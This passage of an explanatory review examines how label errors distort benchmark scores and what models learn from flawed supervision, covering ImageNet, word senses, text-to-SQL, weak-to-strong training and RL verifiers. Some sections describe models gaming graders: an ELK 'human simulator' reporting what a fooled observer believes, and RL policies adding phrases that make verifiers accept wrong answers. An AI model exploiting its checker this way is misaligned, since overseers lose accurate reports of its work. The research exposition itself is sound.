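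The reversal is also less general than the best-known examples suggest. The rank correlation between the models' order on the original labels and their order on the corrected labels is −0.13, calculated from the 34 pairs of ranks in the study's appendix. A correlation of −1 would mean that correction exactly reversed the order, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. AlexNet and two versions of the small network SqueezeNet rank near the bottom with either set of labels, which fits poorly with the idea that weaker models avoid reproducing the labellers' mistakes. Without those three the correlation is −0.45, so there is a reversal among the other 31.

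Even there, the models differ in more than size. Seven designs appear in the list twice, once from PyTorch and once from Keras. In six of these pairs, the PyTorch copy scored higher on the corrected labels, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. The twelve best classifiers on the corrected labels all came from PyTorch, while NASNet-large and Xception were available only from Keras, so differences in training or image preparation may account for part of their fall. Resemblance to the flagging model can't explain everything either, since one copy of ResNet-50 came second and the other 28th.

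Northcutt and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13 classifiers on CIFAR-10, and again smaller models did better on the corrected labels. But that test had only 18 images, so VGG-11's lead over the larger VGG-19, 67% to 39%, is a difference of five images.

No published reply appears to have tested the selection effect directly, though a complete relabelling of the validation set now makes such a test possible. Volkov and colleagues asked trained annotators to review all 50,000 photographs, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. The new labels raised the accuracy of conventional classifiers, which learn from ImageNet's own training labels, by up to 1.2%. Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, gained 5–6%. Conventional classifiers would be expected to gain less if they had been getting credit for reproducing wrong labels and lost it after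 the correction. However, the annotators saw suggestions from multimodal language models during a second round of checking, which may have biased the new labels in favour of those models.

The 2021 study therefore shows that classifiers gained some points from wrong labels, at most about 0.6 for NASNet-large. It is still unclear whether larger models had learned more of the labellers' mistakes.

### Word senses: a lead that disappeared

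The evidence is stronger in word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) scored 11 systems' answers to 4,861 test items against three sets of labels: the standard ones, a re-annotation published by other researchers in 2022, and a further correction by three professional lexicographers. The answers stayed fixed, so any change in a system's score comes from the labels.

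One correction was to the label for "study" in the sentence "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth." The older label gave the word the meaning of a detailed inspection. The next sentence in the text refers to "the report", and all three lexicographers chose the meaning of a written document.

| System | Standard labels | 2022 labels | Lexicographers' labels | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
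| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | +10.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% | +9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% | +9.7 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% | −1.4 |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% | +3.1 |
| BEM | 76.6% | 79.3% | 79.7% | +3.1 |
| Always the commonest sense | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.6% | +2.7 |

SANDWiCH, ConSeC, BEM and ESCHER are specialised systems trained on text that people had labelled with word senses. They mostly gained about three points from the two corrections together, and less than one from the lexicographers' step alone. The large language models at the top of the table gained about ten points in total, including three to four from the lexicographers' step.

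SANDWiCH led all 11 systems on the standard labels but came sixth on the lexicographers' labels, more than ten points behind GPT-5.5. Unlike in the ImageNet study, this reversal occurred on the whole test. If the lexicographers' labels are right, SANDWiCH's score on the standard labels was higher than its true accuracy, because it gained more from wrong answers that matched wrong labels than it lost from correct answers that were marked wrong.

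GPT-5.5's gain implies that at least 10.2% of the standard labels were wrong. Under the formula for given-label accuracy, SANDWiCH, with a true accuracy of 85.2%, would have scored at most 78% on those labels if its mistakes were unrelated to the labellers'. It scored 86.6%. The same calculation gives at most 86.3% for GPT-5.5, close to its actual 85.4%. Items that are difficult for everyone could explain some of SANDWiCH's excess, but they should have raised GPT-5.5's score as well.

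As with ImageNet, a model influenced which labels people reviewed. The lexicographers saw only 363 items, and for each one at least six of eight GPT-5.5 configurations had disagreed with the label. They changed 211 of the labels. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that this selection favours language models. They point out that Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, still gained 3.3 points from the last step, but similar models may share biases. The 2022 re-annotation is better evidence because it predates all three leading language models. Those models gained 6.3 to 6.9 points from it, while ConSeC, BEM and ESCHER gained 2.4 to 3.1 and SANDWiCH lost half a point.

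If the specialised systems make the same mistakes as the labellers, they may have learned them from their training data. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor, a standard training collection with 226,036 labelled words. The new label differed from the existing one 21.3% of the time. They then retrained three systems on the new labels and changed nothing else.

| System | Gain on standard labels | Gain on 2022 labels | Gain on lexicographers' labels |
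|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | +3.4 | +6.2 | +7.9 |
| ESCHER | +2.8 | +5.5 | +6.8 |
| ConSeC | +2.4 | +5.3 | +7.4 |

After retraining, all three systems did better on the standard test labels, which people wrote long before GPT-5.5 existed. A system that had only learned GPT-5.5's quirks should have done worse on them. The old training labels had apparently overused the first sense listed in WordNet, the dictionary that defines the choices. Retraining raised accuracy by 11.7 to 17.6 points on items for which another sense was correct, and lowered it by 0.5 to 3.3 points on the rest.

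The mistakes learned from SemCor therefore lowered these systems' scores overall, even on flawed test labels, although some of the mistakes did gain them points. The retrained systems improved by about seven points on the lexicographers' labels but only two to three on the standard labels, partly because they stopped agreeing with some of the wrong standard labels. This is the clearest sign of exploitation among the benchmark cases, because specialised systems received credit for mistakes they shared with the labellers, and that credit was large enough to decide first place in the test.

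### Why keeping the hard items collects wrong labels

When models do well on a benchmark, its makers often build a harder one from the items that models still fail. But a model is also marked wrong when its answer is right and the label is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Haolin Guo measures the consequences on ImageNet's validation photographs, treating the labels from Volkov and colleagues as correct.

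Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels among all the photographs, $f$ the share of photographs that remain after the selection, and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled photographs that remain. The share of wrong labels in the new benchmark is then

$$\theta=\frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

The share of wrong labels among the remaining photographs exceeds the overall share, $\pi$, whenever wrongly labelled photographs are more likely to remain than the average photograph. Across ImageNet, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. One ResNet-50 got about a quarter of the photographs wrong, and 28% of those had a wrong label. When Guo kept only the photographs that all 66 classifiers in a test group got wrong, 1,892 remained and the share rose to 61%. This strictest selection kept about 21% of the wrongly labelled photographs but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. On average, the share of wrong labels grew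 by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of photographs halved.

Better classifiers make the problem worse, because they solve more of the correctly labelled items, so mislabelled ones make up a larger share of those they fail. Human checking can prevent this. ImageNet-A, for instance, consists of photographs that a classifier had failed and that people then selected as clear pictures of single objects. In a sample of that benchmark, 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. Guo also took 5,735 photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had failed, and kept the 444 that two separate relabellings confirmed as correctly labelled pictures of one object. Other classifiers scored 44% on these, compared with 22% on the full selection. The 444 photographs were still difficult, but about half of the apparent failures on the full selection had come from wrong labels.

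ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark, gathered images that CLIP, a model trained on pairs of pictures and captions, could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half came from ImageNet, and for 32% of those, none of the accepted answers was correct.

### What correction changed on ImageNet-Hard

Guo rescored 103 models on ImageNet-Hard. The most striking change was in effective robustness, which measures whether a model handles unusual images better than its ordinary accuracy would suggest. It is the model's accuracy on the hard benchmark minus the accuracy that a fitted line predicts from its ImageNet accuracy. Twenty-two models trained on images and text averaged −3.7 points with the original labels, which made them look less robust than conventional classifiers, and +2.1 with the corrected labels, which made them look more robust.

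The change of sign is uncertain. In the half of the benchmark taken from ImageNet, where people made the corrections, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative. In the other half it rose from +6.5 to +14.7, but two AI models made those corrections, choosing among answers that an image-text model had helped propose. Correction helped the image-text models in both halves. Guo suggests, without testing it, that the wrong labels hurt them most because CLIP had selected the images. The result is a case of distorted scores, and gives no reason to think that the conventional classifiers did well by reproducing mistakes.

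The most accurate model's results come closer to exploitation. On photographs from the ImageNet half that contained one of ImageNet's classes, its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3% when only classes visible in the picture counted. It gained about nine percentage points because 26% of its previous errors now counted as correct, and lost about eight because 13% of its previous successes had named something that was not in the picture. It also matched the accepted answers on 50.8% of 697 photographs in which the annotators had found none of ImageNet's thousand classes.

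A model that agrees with so many labels naming absent objects probably shares the labellers' mistakes. However, the annotators were not specialists and may have rejected some correct labels, which would explain part of the agreement. The two relabellings that Guo compared differ on whether the original label is correct for 14% of ImageNet photographs. In any case, the models' ranking changed little, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places in the ImageNet half.

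### Database queries: a reshuffled leaderboard

In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The reference label is a query written by a person, and the model is marked correct if its query returns the same result. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined two popular benchmarks with the help of an AI reviewer, and human experts made the final decisions. They found errors in 52.8% of the 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of the 121 examples in Spider 2.0-Snow that have public reference queries. These errors include ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries.

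Some of the errors are easy to reproduce. One BIRD question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its hint equates those grades with "K-12", which includes kindergarten. The reference query makes the same mistake. A system is therefore marked correct if it follows the hint, and may be marked wrong if it leaves out kindergarten as the question requires.

To measure the effect on the leaderboard, Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of 100 examples from BIRD's development set and ran 16 publicly available systems on the original and corrected versions. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and systems moved by up to nine places in either direction. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The rankings before and after correction had a correlation of 0.32.

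Sampling alone is unlikely to explain the reshuffle, because with the original labels, the ranking on the same 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set. Still, with so few questions, systems a few points apart could swap places by chance.

These results show that the scores were distorted badly enough to mislead anyone who used the leaderboard to choose a system, but they don't show how much any system gained from the errors. Jin and colleagues corrected questions and hints as well as reference queries, so the systems were partly answering different questions the second time. A system whose score fell may have lost credit for matching faulty queries, or it may have handled the new wording badly. Scoring each system's original queries against the corrected references, only on examples where the question and hint hadn't changed, could distinguish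 these explanations.

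## Does a model trained on flawed labels learn the task or the labeller's mistakes?

Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the reference labels, whether or not those labels are correct. When Philippov and colleagues retrained word-sense systems on better labels, the systems improved, which suggests that they had previously learned some of the annotators' mistakes. Researchers disagree about how general this problem is and which mistakes a model will learn.

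Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the pessimistic argument in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He says that people who rate a model's outputs make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of their ratings therefore includes the errors, and a model that predicts the ratings perfectly has learned which outputs people overrate. Yudkowsky adds that a powerful system that maximised such ratings would kill the people giving them. That claim concerns reward-driven training, but the argument about learning errors applies to any training on human labels.

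How far the first step holds depends on the error rate $\eta(x)$. A classifier normally gives a probability $q_k(x)$ to each possible label $k$, and training minimises the average of $-\log q_{\tilde y}(x)$, a penalty for giving the reference label $\tilde y$ a low probability. For each input, the average penalty is lowest when $q_k(x)=P(\tilde y=k\mid x)$, so the best predictor's probabilities reproduce every predictable error, even rare ones. If, as before, a labeller passes 40% of invalid long answers, this predictor gives every such answer a 40% chance of passing, even if it can distinguish invalid answers from valid ones.

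Developers usually take the most likely label as the model's answer, though, and here that is still "invalid". The answer repeats the labeller's error only where the labeller makes it more than half the time, the same threshold as before. The argument also assumes the best possible predictor of the labels, which training may not produce.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes what such a predictor might look like in a very capable system, using the imagined example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. To predict well, it must represent what happens in the room, including any tampering with the camera. The developers then train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People who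 watch the footage provide the reference labels, and the developers use only cases simple enough for those people to be confident.

Two different reporters fit these labels. A "direct translator" answers from the system's own representation of the room. A "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two agree whenever the footage is accurate. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show it still in place, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

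When the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters fit them equally well, and the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons why that might be the simulator. If the system represents the world in far more detail than a person does, translating that representation could take more computation than imitating the person. A system that predicts scenes with people in them may also contain a model of how people think, which the reporter could reuse. Systematic mistakes in the labels add a third reason, because the simulator reproduces them and so fits the labels better.

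Christiano and colleagues nevertheless consider label errors the more tractable part of the problem. If training favours the translator to begin with, it can tolerate a few errors, and the tolerance grows as the reporter needs less data. A reporter that learns from 10,000 labels can cope with an error rate well below one in 10,000, because its training set will then probably contain no errors at all. They suggest several untested remedies:

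- penalise the reporter only for answers that a person finds clearly worse than an alternative;
- train an AI critic to point out how a person might be mistaken, so that the person can decline to judge;
- recheck the few labels that do most to push the reporter towards simulation.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to look for a simulator by testing whether a second model can predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity.

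### Networks that learn from mostly wrong labels

Experiments with artificial errors seem to suggest the opposite. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added many randomly labelled images to correctly labelled ones. A network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one still recognised 91% of handwritten digits in a correctly labelled test set. Another network, trained with ten random labels for every correct one, reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

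Some of the random labels are right by chance. With ten digits and 100 random labels for every clean one, about 10.9% of an image's copies have the correct label, and 9.9% have each of the nine wrong labels. The correct label is still the most common, even though 89% of the labels are wrong. With more than two classes, the threshold is therefore the point at which some wrong label becomes more likely than the correct one, and the overall error rate can be far above one half before that happens.

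The training objective shows why the random labels do so little harm. With $\alpha$ random labels for each correct one and $m$ classes, the average penalty for an image of true class $y$ is

$$-\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\log q_y(x)\;-\;\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log q_k(x).$$

The first term pulls the prediction towards the correct class. The second pulls it equally towards all classes, which makes the model less confident without favouring any wrong answer. Training then takes more data. The network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on the digits when each came with ten random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. If the labeller's errors all went to one wrong class, the second term would pull towards that class alone, and more data would not cancel that pull.

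Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favoured particular classes. They added 20 labels for each correct one and, for each true digit, made one wrong digit increasingly likely. In one version, this was the digit that networks most often confuse with the true one. Accuracy stayed close to its level with purely random labels until the favoured wrong digit was about as likely as the correct one.

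Critics of Yudkowsky's argument have cited these results as evidence that predictable human errors will do little harm to a model. The reply is that the correct label was still the most probable one wherever the networks did well. The critics are right that Yudkowsky's description covers many errors that would not change a model's answers. For example, a labeller who marks 20% of 1s as 7s makes a regular and easily described error, but a model trained on enough of those labels will still answer "1". But the argument depends on inputs that labellers usually get wrong in the same way, and the experiments contain none. The errors in the experiments depended only on an image's class.

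Such inputs are probably rare among ordinary photographs, since all three workers in Wei and colleagues' study chose the same wrong class on only about 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 images. They are probably more common when a task exceeds the labellers' abilities, as in the vault example.

### Random and systematic errors in heart scans

*Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* compares random and systematic errors on the same task. The researchers used 500 heart ultrasound images on which people had outlined the left ventricle, its muscle wall and the left atrium. They damaged a share of the training and validation outlines and tested the network on correct ones. Some damaged outlines had a piece missing, some had displaced boundaries, and in others one structure was labelled as another. Random errors could affect any structure. Systematic errors repeated one mistake: the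 missing piece was always in the ventricle, the boundaries always shrank, or the muscle wall was always labelled as ventricle.

Random errors had little effect on the network's accuracy. Systematic errors did more harm, mainly by shrinking boundaries and merging structures, although the researchers judge that the network coped with moderate levels, up to 50% of the images. The threshold predicts something similar, because up to that point the correct outline is at least as common as the wrong one. Unlike consistent shrinkage, random boundary errors also partly cancel out, because some enlarge a structure and others shrink it.

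The comparison is uneven because the two kinds of error affected the same number of images but did not degrade the labels equally. The consistently shrunken outlines had a Dice score of 0.52 against the originals, while the randomly distorted ones had 0.68, so the systematic labels were worse to begin with. The merged structures provide better evidence, because there the systematic labels were closer to the originals than the random ones were (0.74 versus 0.53) and still markedly lowered the network's performance. However, the test set had only about 50 images, and all the errors were artificial.

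During training, the researchers also tried replacing suspect outlines with the network's recent predictions. When 25% of the images had randomly placed gaps, this raised the Dice score of the damaged labels from 0.85 to 0.96. When the gap was always in the ventricle, the score rose only from 0.68 to 0.75. The network may have started to reproduce the gap, which would make its predictions poor replacements. The method may also have flagged fewer of the damaged outlines.

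### Students that outperform weak supervisors

In all these experiments, researchers invented the errors. Weak-to-strong training uses errors that a labeller makes because it lacks ability. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it at OpenAI as a model of a future problem, in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. This weak supervisor's labels then served to train a much larger model, the student. For comparison, they trained the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The measure of success is

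$$\text{performance gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}},$$

where each term is an accuracy on correct labels. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0, and one that does as well as if its labels had been correct scores 1.

In one image experiment, a student model was trained on labels from AlexNet, which had an accuracy of 56.6%. The student used a representation from DINO, a family of image models that learn without labels. It reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct labels. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, or about 42%.

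The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language benchmarks, students recovered at least 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, usually recovering about 10%. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to the human judgements in Yudkowsky's argument.

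Burns and colleagues found several signs that students were imitating their supervisors' mistakes. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right, but the students often agreed noticeably more than that. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy rose and then fell, even within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 more percentage points of the performance gap than training to the end. Stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest captured only about a third of that benefit. Toner and Storkey found flawed validation labels adequate for early stopping, but such labels are not adequate here because they contain the same errors the student is learning from its supervisor.

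Agreement on wrong labels overstates imitation, because both models would make some of the same mistakes however they were trained. Comparing the student with the ceiling, which is the same model trained on correct labels, gives a better estimate. In the image experiment, the student was wrong 35.8% of the time and the ceiling 25.1%, so the flawed labels account for a net 10.7 points, less than a third of the student's errors.

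Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues reduced copying further by adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less when the two models were similar in size, and on some datasets it made results worse. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, helped on chess but hardly at all on the other tasks.

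The most informative experiment varied the kind of error while keeping the error rate the same. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers on a model's internal representation of science exam questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. When trained on the supervisor's labels, the student ended up barely more accurate than the supervisor. When trained on equally inaccurate labels with random errors, it became far more accurate than its labels. In a third version, the researchers added random errors to the labels of a supervisor the student could imitate. The student's accuracy came close to that of the supervisor without the added errors, so it had learned the systematic errors but not the random ones.

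This makes the encouraging result for larger students harder to extend to human supervisors. A large language model is unlikely to have learned the quirks of a small one, but it has learned a great deal about human behaviour, including human mistakes, from its training text. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that imitation may therefore be a bigger problem with human labels. They also warn that the same text contains examples of people performing many of the test tasks, which may make a student's ability unusually easy to bring out. The DINO experiment avoids this problem, but not the one with imitation.

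Some of a student model's failures may not come from imitating its supervisor. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues looked for cases in which a strong model was confidently wrong while its weak supervisor was uncertain. They tested four training pipelines, some of them reward-driven, on two datasets of preferences between chatbot replies. The strong model's variance predicted these failures better than its covariance with the weak model did.

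### Which errors a student inherits

Later theory explains why a student drops some errors and keeps others. The simplest reason is that it may be unable to represent some of them. In *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), a supervisor's labels are $f+e$, where $f$ is the correct function and $e$ the supervisor's error. The student learns the closest match to these labels among the functions it can represent. Li and Cai split the error into a part that the student can represent, $e_{\text{in}}$, and a part that it cannot, $e_{\text{out}}$. The average squared errors are then

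$$\text{supervisor}=\lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2+\lVert e_{\text{out}}\rVert^2,\qquad \text{student}=A+\lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2,$$

where $A$ is the error that the student would have even with correct labels. The student inherits all of $e_{\text{in}}$ and none of $e_{\text{out}}$, and it beats its supervisor whenever $\lVert e_{\text{out}}\rVert^2$ exceeds $A$.

The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best teacher. A student will learn more from a supervisor whose errors are large but related to a feature the student cannot detect than from one whose errors are small but related to answer length, which it can detect. Li and Cai give an example of two situations in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the largest errors are related to features the student can detect. They cite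 earlier work by Goel and colleagues in which the benefit of weak supervision also depended on how the supervisor and student differed.

A developer cannot tell from the supervisors' labels alone whether a student trained on them will be more or less accurate than its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two cases with identical inputs and identical supervisor labels. In one, training on a particular supervisor's labels gives a student whose squared error is 3 lower than the supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. Distinguishing the cases requires some correct labels, but the number needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many supervisors are being compared, not on the size of the student's representation.

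These results cover only squared error and linear learners whose settings do not depend on the labels. A student trained with squared error is also more vulnerable than a classifier, because its best prediction is the average label. Even an uncommon systematic error shifts that average, whereas a classifier's best prediction changes only once errors reach half the labels.

A student can sometimes escape errors that it is able to represent. In the linear models that Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse, the teacher's error is an exact function of the input, so an unrestricted student with enough data would copy it completely. They identify three ways to avoid this:

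1. The student can make up for a teacher that fitted its own training data too closely. Developers limit overfitting with regularisation, which in this case is a penalty on large coefficients. If the teacher's penalty was too weak, the student can improve on it by applying its own. If the teacher's penalty was already at or above the best level, the student can't beat it this way.
2. The student's penalty can suit the task better, for instance because it is lower on the features that matter. The student can then win even if the teacher chose the best strength for its own simpler penalty.
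3. The student can learn the easy part of a task from the teacher while keeping knowledge from earlier training that the teacher lacks. Moniri and Hassani show this for small neural networks.

Holding a student back from its labels also limits how much of the task it learns. *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) analyses this tradeoff for ordinary fine-tuning. In its setup, a strong model must learn a new style, such as answering like a pirate, from a weak model that has the style but gets facts wrong. If the strong model follows the weak labels closely, its error is at least about $\sigma^2$, the variance of the mistakes in those labels. If it stays close to its original behaviour, it avoids the mistakes but does not learn the style, and its error is about $w^2\delta^2$, where $w$ is the weight it originally gave to the old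 style and $\delta$ is the distance between the two styles. Every setting in between has some error from one source or the other.

Somerstep and colleagues describe the first outcome as learning to emulate the weak model's mistakes, but their theorem assumes those mistakes are random. The student inherits these mistakes because the analysis fits each prompt's label separately, so errors on different prompts can't average out as they did for Rolnick and colleagues. The theorem is therefore better evidence about copying individual labels than about learning a systematic pattern.

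Their remedy is to show the strong model several weak examples in its prompt, have it write its own answer to each training question, and train it on those answers. In one of their examples, a weak model answering in pirate style named John Wayne as the star of *The Left Handed Gun*. Given other pirate-style answers in its prompt, GPT-3.5 kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman. This works when the strong model can separate the style from the mistakes. If every example were long, the strong model might reasonably treat length as part of the style.

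A supervisor that relies on a shortcut can also make systematic label errors. If it has learned to recognise cows by the pasture around them, it may label cows on sand as camels, and the student then trains on those labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse a simplified regression version of this problem. They let the share of unusual cases, such as cows on sand, differ between the supervisor's training data and the data it labels for the student. When the shares are equal, the student always outperforms its supervisor given enough labels. As the difference grows, the student's advantage tends to shrink, and it can disappear even with unlimited labels.

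Experiments on image collections with misleading backgrounds and similar biases supported the theory. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a training objective that gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability. This produced consistent gains across ten pairs of models when the shares differed widely. Burns and colleagues had tried the same kind of objective without selecting confident examples and found no benefit, so the gains may come from the selection, although the tasks also differed.

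### Correcting the loss for known error rates

Another approach leaves the labels as they are and builds the labeller's error rates into training. It uses the matrix $T$ of class-conditional error rates, where $T_{ij}$ is the chance that an item of true class $i$ receives label $j$. Developers can estimate it from a small set of items with known answers. The model predicts a probability $p_i(x)$ for each true class, and the training program converts these into predicted labels:

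$$q_j(x)=\sum_i p_i(x)\,T_{ij}.$$

Developers train the model by comparing $q$ with the flawed labels, then use $p$ at test time. If errors depend only on the true class and $T$ is accurate and invertible, the best fit to the flawed labels makes $p$ equal to the true probabilities.

Suppose a lenient grader passes every correct answer and 20% of wrong ones. If $p$ is the model's estimate that an answer is correct, the predicted chance of a pass is $p+0.2(1-p)$. In a set of answers that are all wrong, 20% pass, and solving $p+0.2(1-p)=0.2$ gives $p=0$, so the correction completely removes the effect of the leniency.

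The grader that favours long answers has the same matrix, because it passes 40% of wrong long answers and no wrong short ones, which averages to 20%. For wrong long answers, the equation becomes $p+0.2(1-p)=0.4$, which gives $p=0.25$. The corrected model still gives these answers a 25% chance of being correct, although all are wrong. It also rates them above wrong short answers, so it still rewards padding.

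Loss correction can even increase the damage, just as correcting the length rule's test score did. The labeller who passes invalid long answers and fails valid short ones is wrong on 20% of each class, so the predicted chance of a "valid" label is $0.8p+0.2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's estimate that the answer is valid. If a model can use only length, the correction raises its estimate for a long answer from 70% to 83%, although the true figure is 50%.

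When the two error rates are equal and below one half, the correction also can't change which of two labels the model gives the higher probability, since $q$ exceeds one half exactly when $p$ does. On inputs the labeller usually gets wrong, the model still predicts the wrong label, with more confidence than before.

A separate matrix for every input would describe such a labeller correctly, but developers can't infer it from the flawed labels alone, because different sets of correct labels could have produced them. Developers can compromise by estimating a matrix for each group of inputs. If the developer of the grading model estimates the rates for long answers alone, the equation for wrong long answers becomes $p+0.4(1-p)=0.4$, and $p$ is again zero. To do this, the developer must suspect in advance that length affects the labeller's errors and have correct labels for enough long answers.

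## What happens when reinforcement learning meets a checker with systematic errors?

In supervised training, the model doesn't choose its inputs or labels, so it can only predict where the labeller goes wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers that a verifier grades, so it can learn to write answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. The verifier might be a program that compares a final number with an answer key, a set of tests that runs a piece of code, or another language model.

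### How training with a verifier works

A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The training program compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group by calculating an advantage, $A_i=(r_i-\bar r)/\sigma_r$, where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation.
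4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each rejected answer has an advantage of about −0.58. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

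This calculation uses only the reward, so training encourages a wrong answer that the verifier accepts (a false positive) as much as a correct one, and discourages a correct answer that the verifier rejects (a false negative) as much as a wrong one.

A classifier repeats a labeller's error only where the labeller makes it more than half the time. Reinforcement learning has no such threshold, because the model gains from any change that makes acceptance more likely. Suppose a model solves 20% of problems and a certain phrase makes the verifier accept half of the wrong answers that contain it. Adding the phrase to every answer raises the acceptance rate from 20% to 60%, though the model solves no more problems than before.

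### Random errors mostly slow training down

If the verifier's errors are random, the model has no phrase to find. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. On average, a correct answer then earns

$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

more than a wrong one. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that ignores correctness, and negative for one that prefers wrong answers.

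Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects training. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, the model's mistakes gradually disappear, however unreliable the verifier. If J is zero, training makes no systematic progress. If J is negative, training drives out the correct answers.

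Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5 as when it is 1. The delay grows near the end of training. With a perfect verifier, rewards hardly vary once most answers are correct, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the remaining signal. False negatives keep the rewards varying, which limits this magnification, so the share of wrong answers shrinks as $1/t$ instead of $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time.

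To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the verdicts of the unit tests. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
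| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The collapse at −0.1 confirms the predicted direction. The experiment can't show that random errors leave the final accuracy unchanged, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. In practice, such runs may never catch up, because developers often penalize the model for moving too far from its original version. Rad and colleagues show that accuracy then settles at a level that depends on J.

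At the same $J$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula explains this result early in training. For a question that the model gets right 12.8% of the time, $J/\sigma(p)$ is about 1.56 when all errors are false negatives and 0.68 when all are false positives, so learning starts more than twice as fast with false negatives. Rad and colleagues instead connect the result with the two late-stage rates, but those rates are better for the verifier without false negatives, which did worse.

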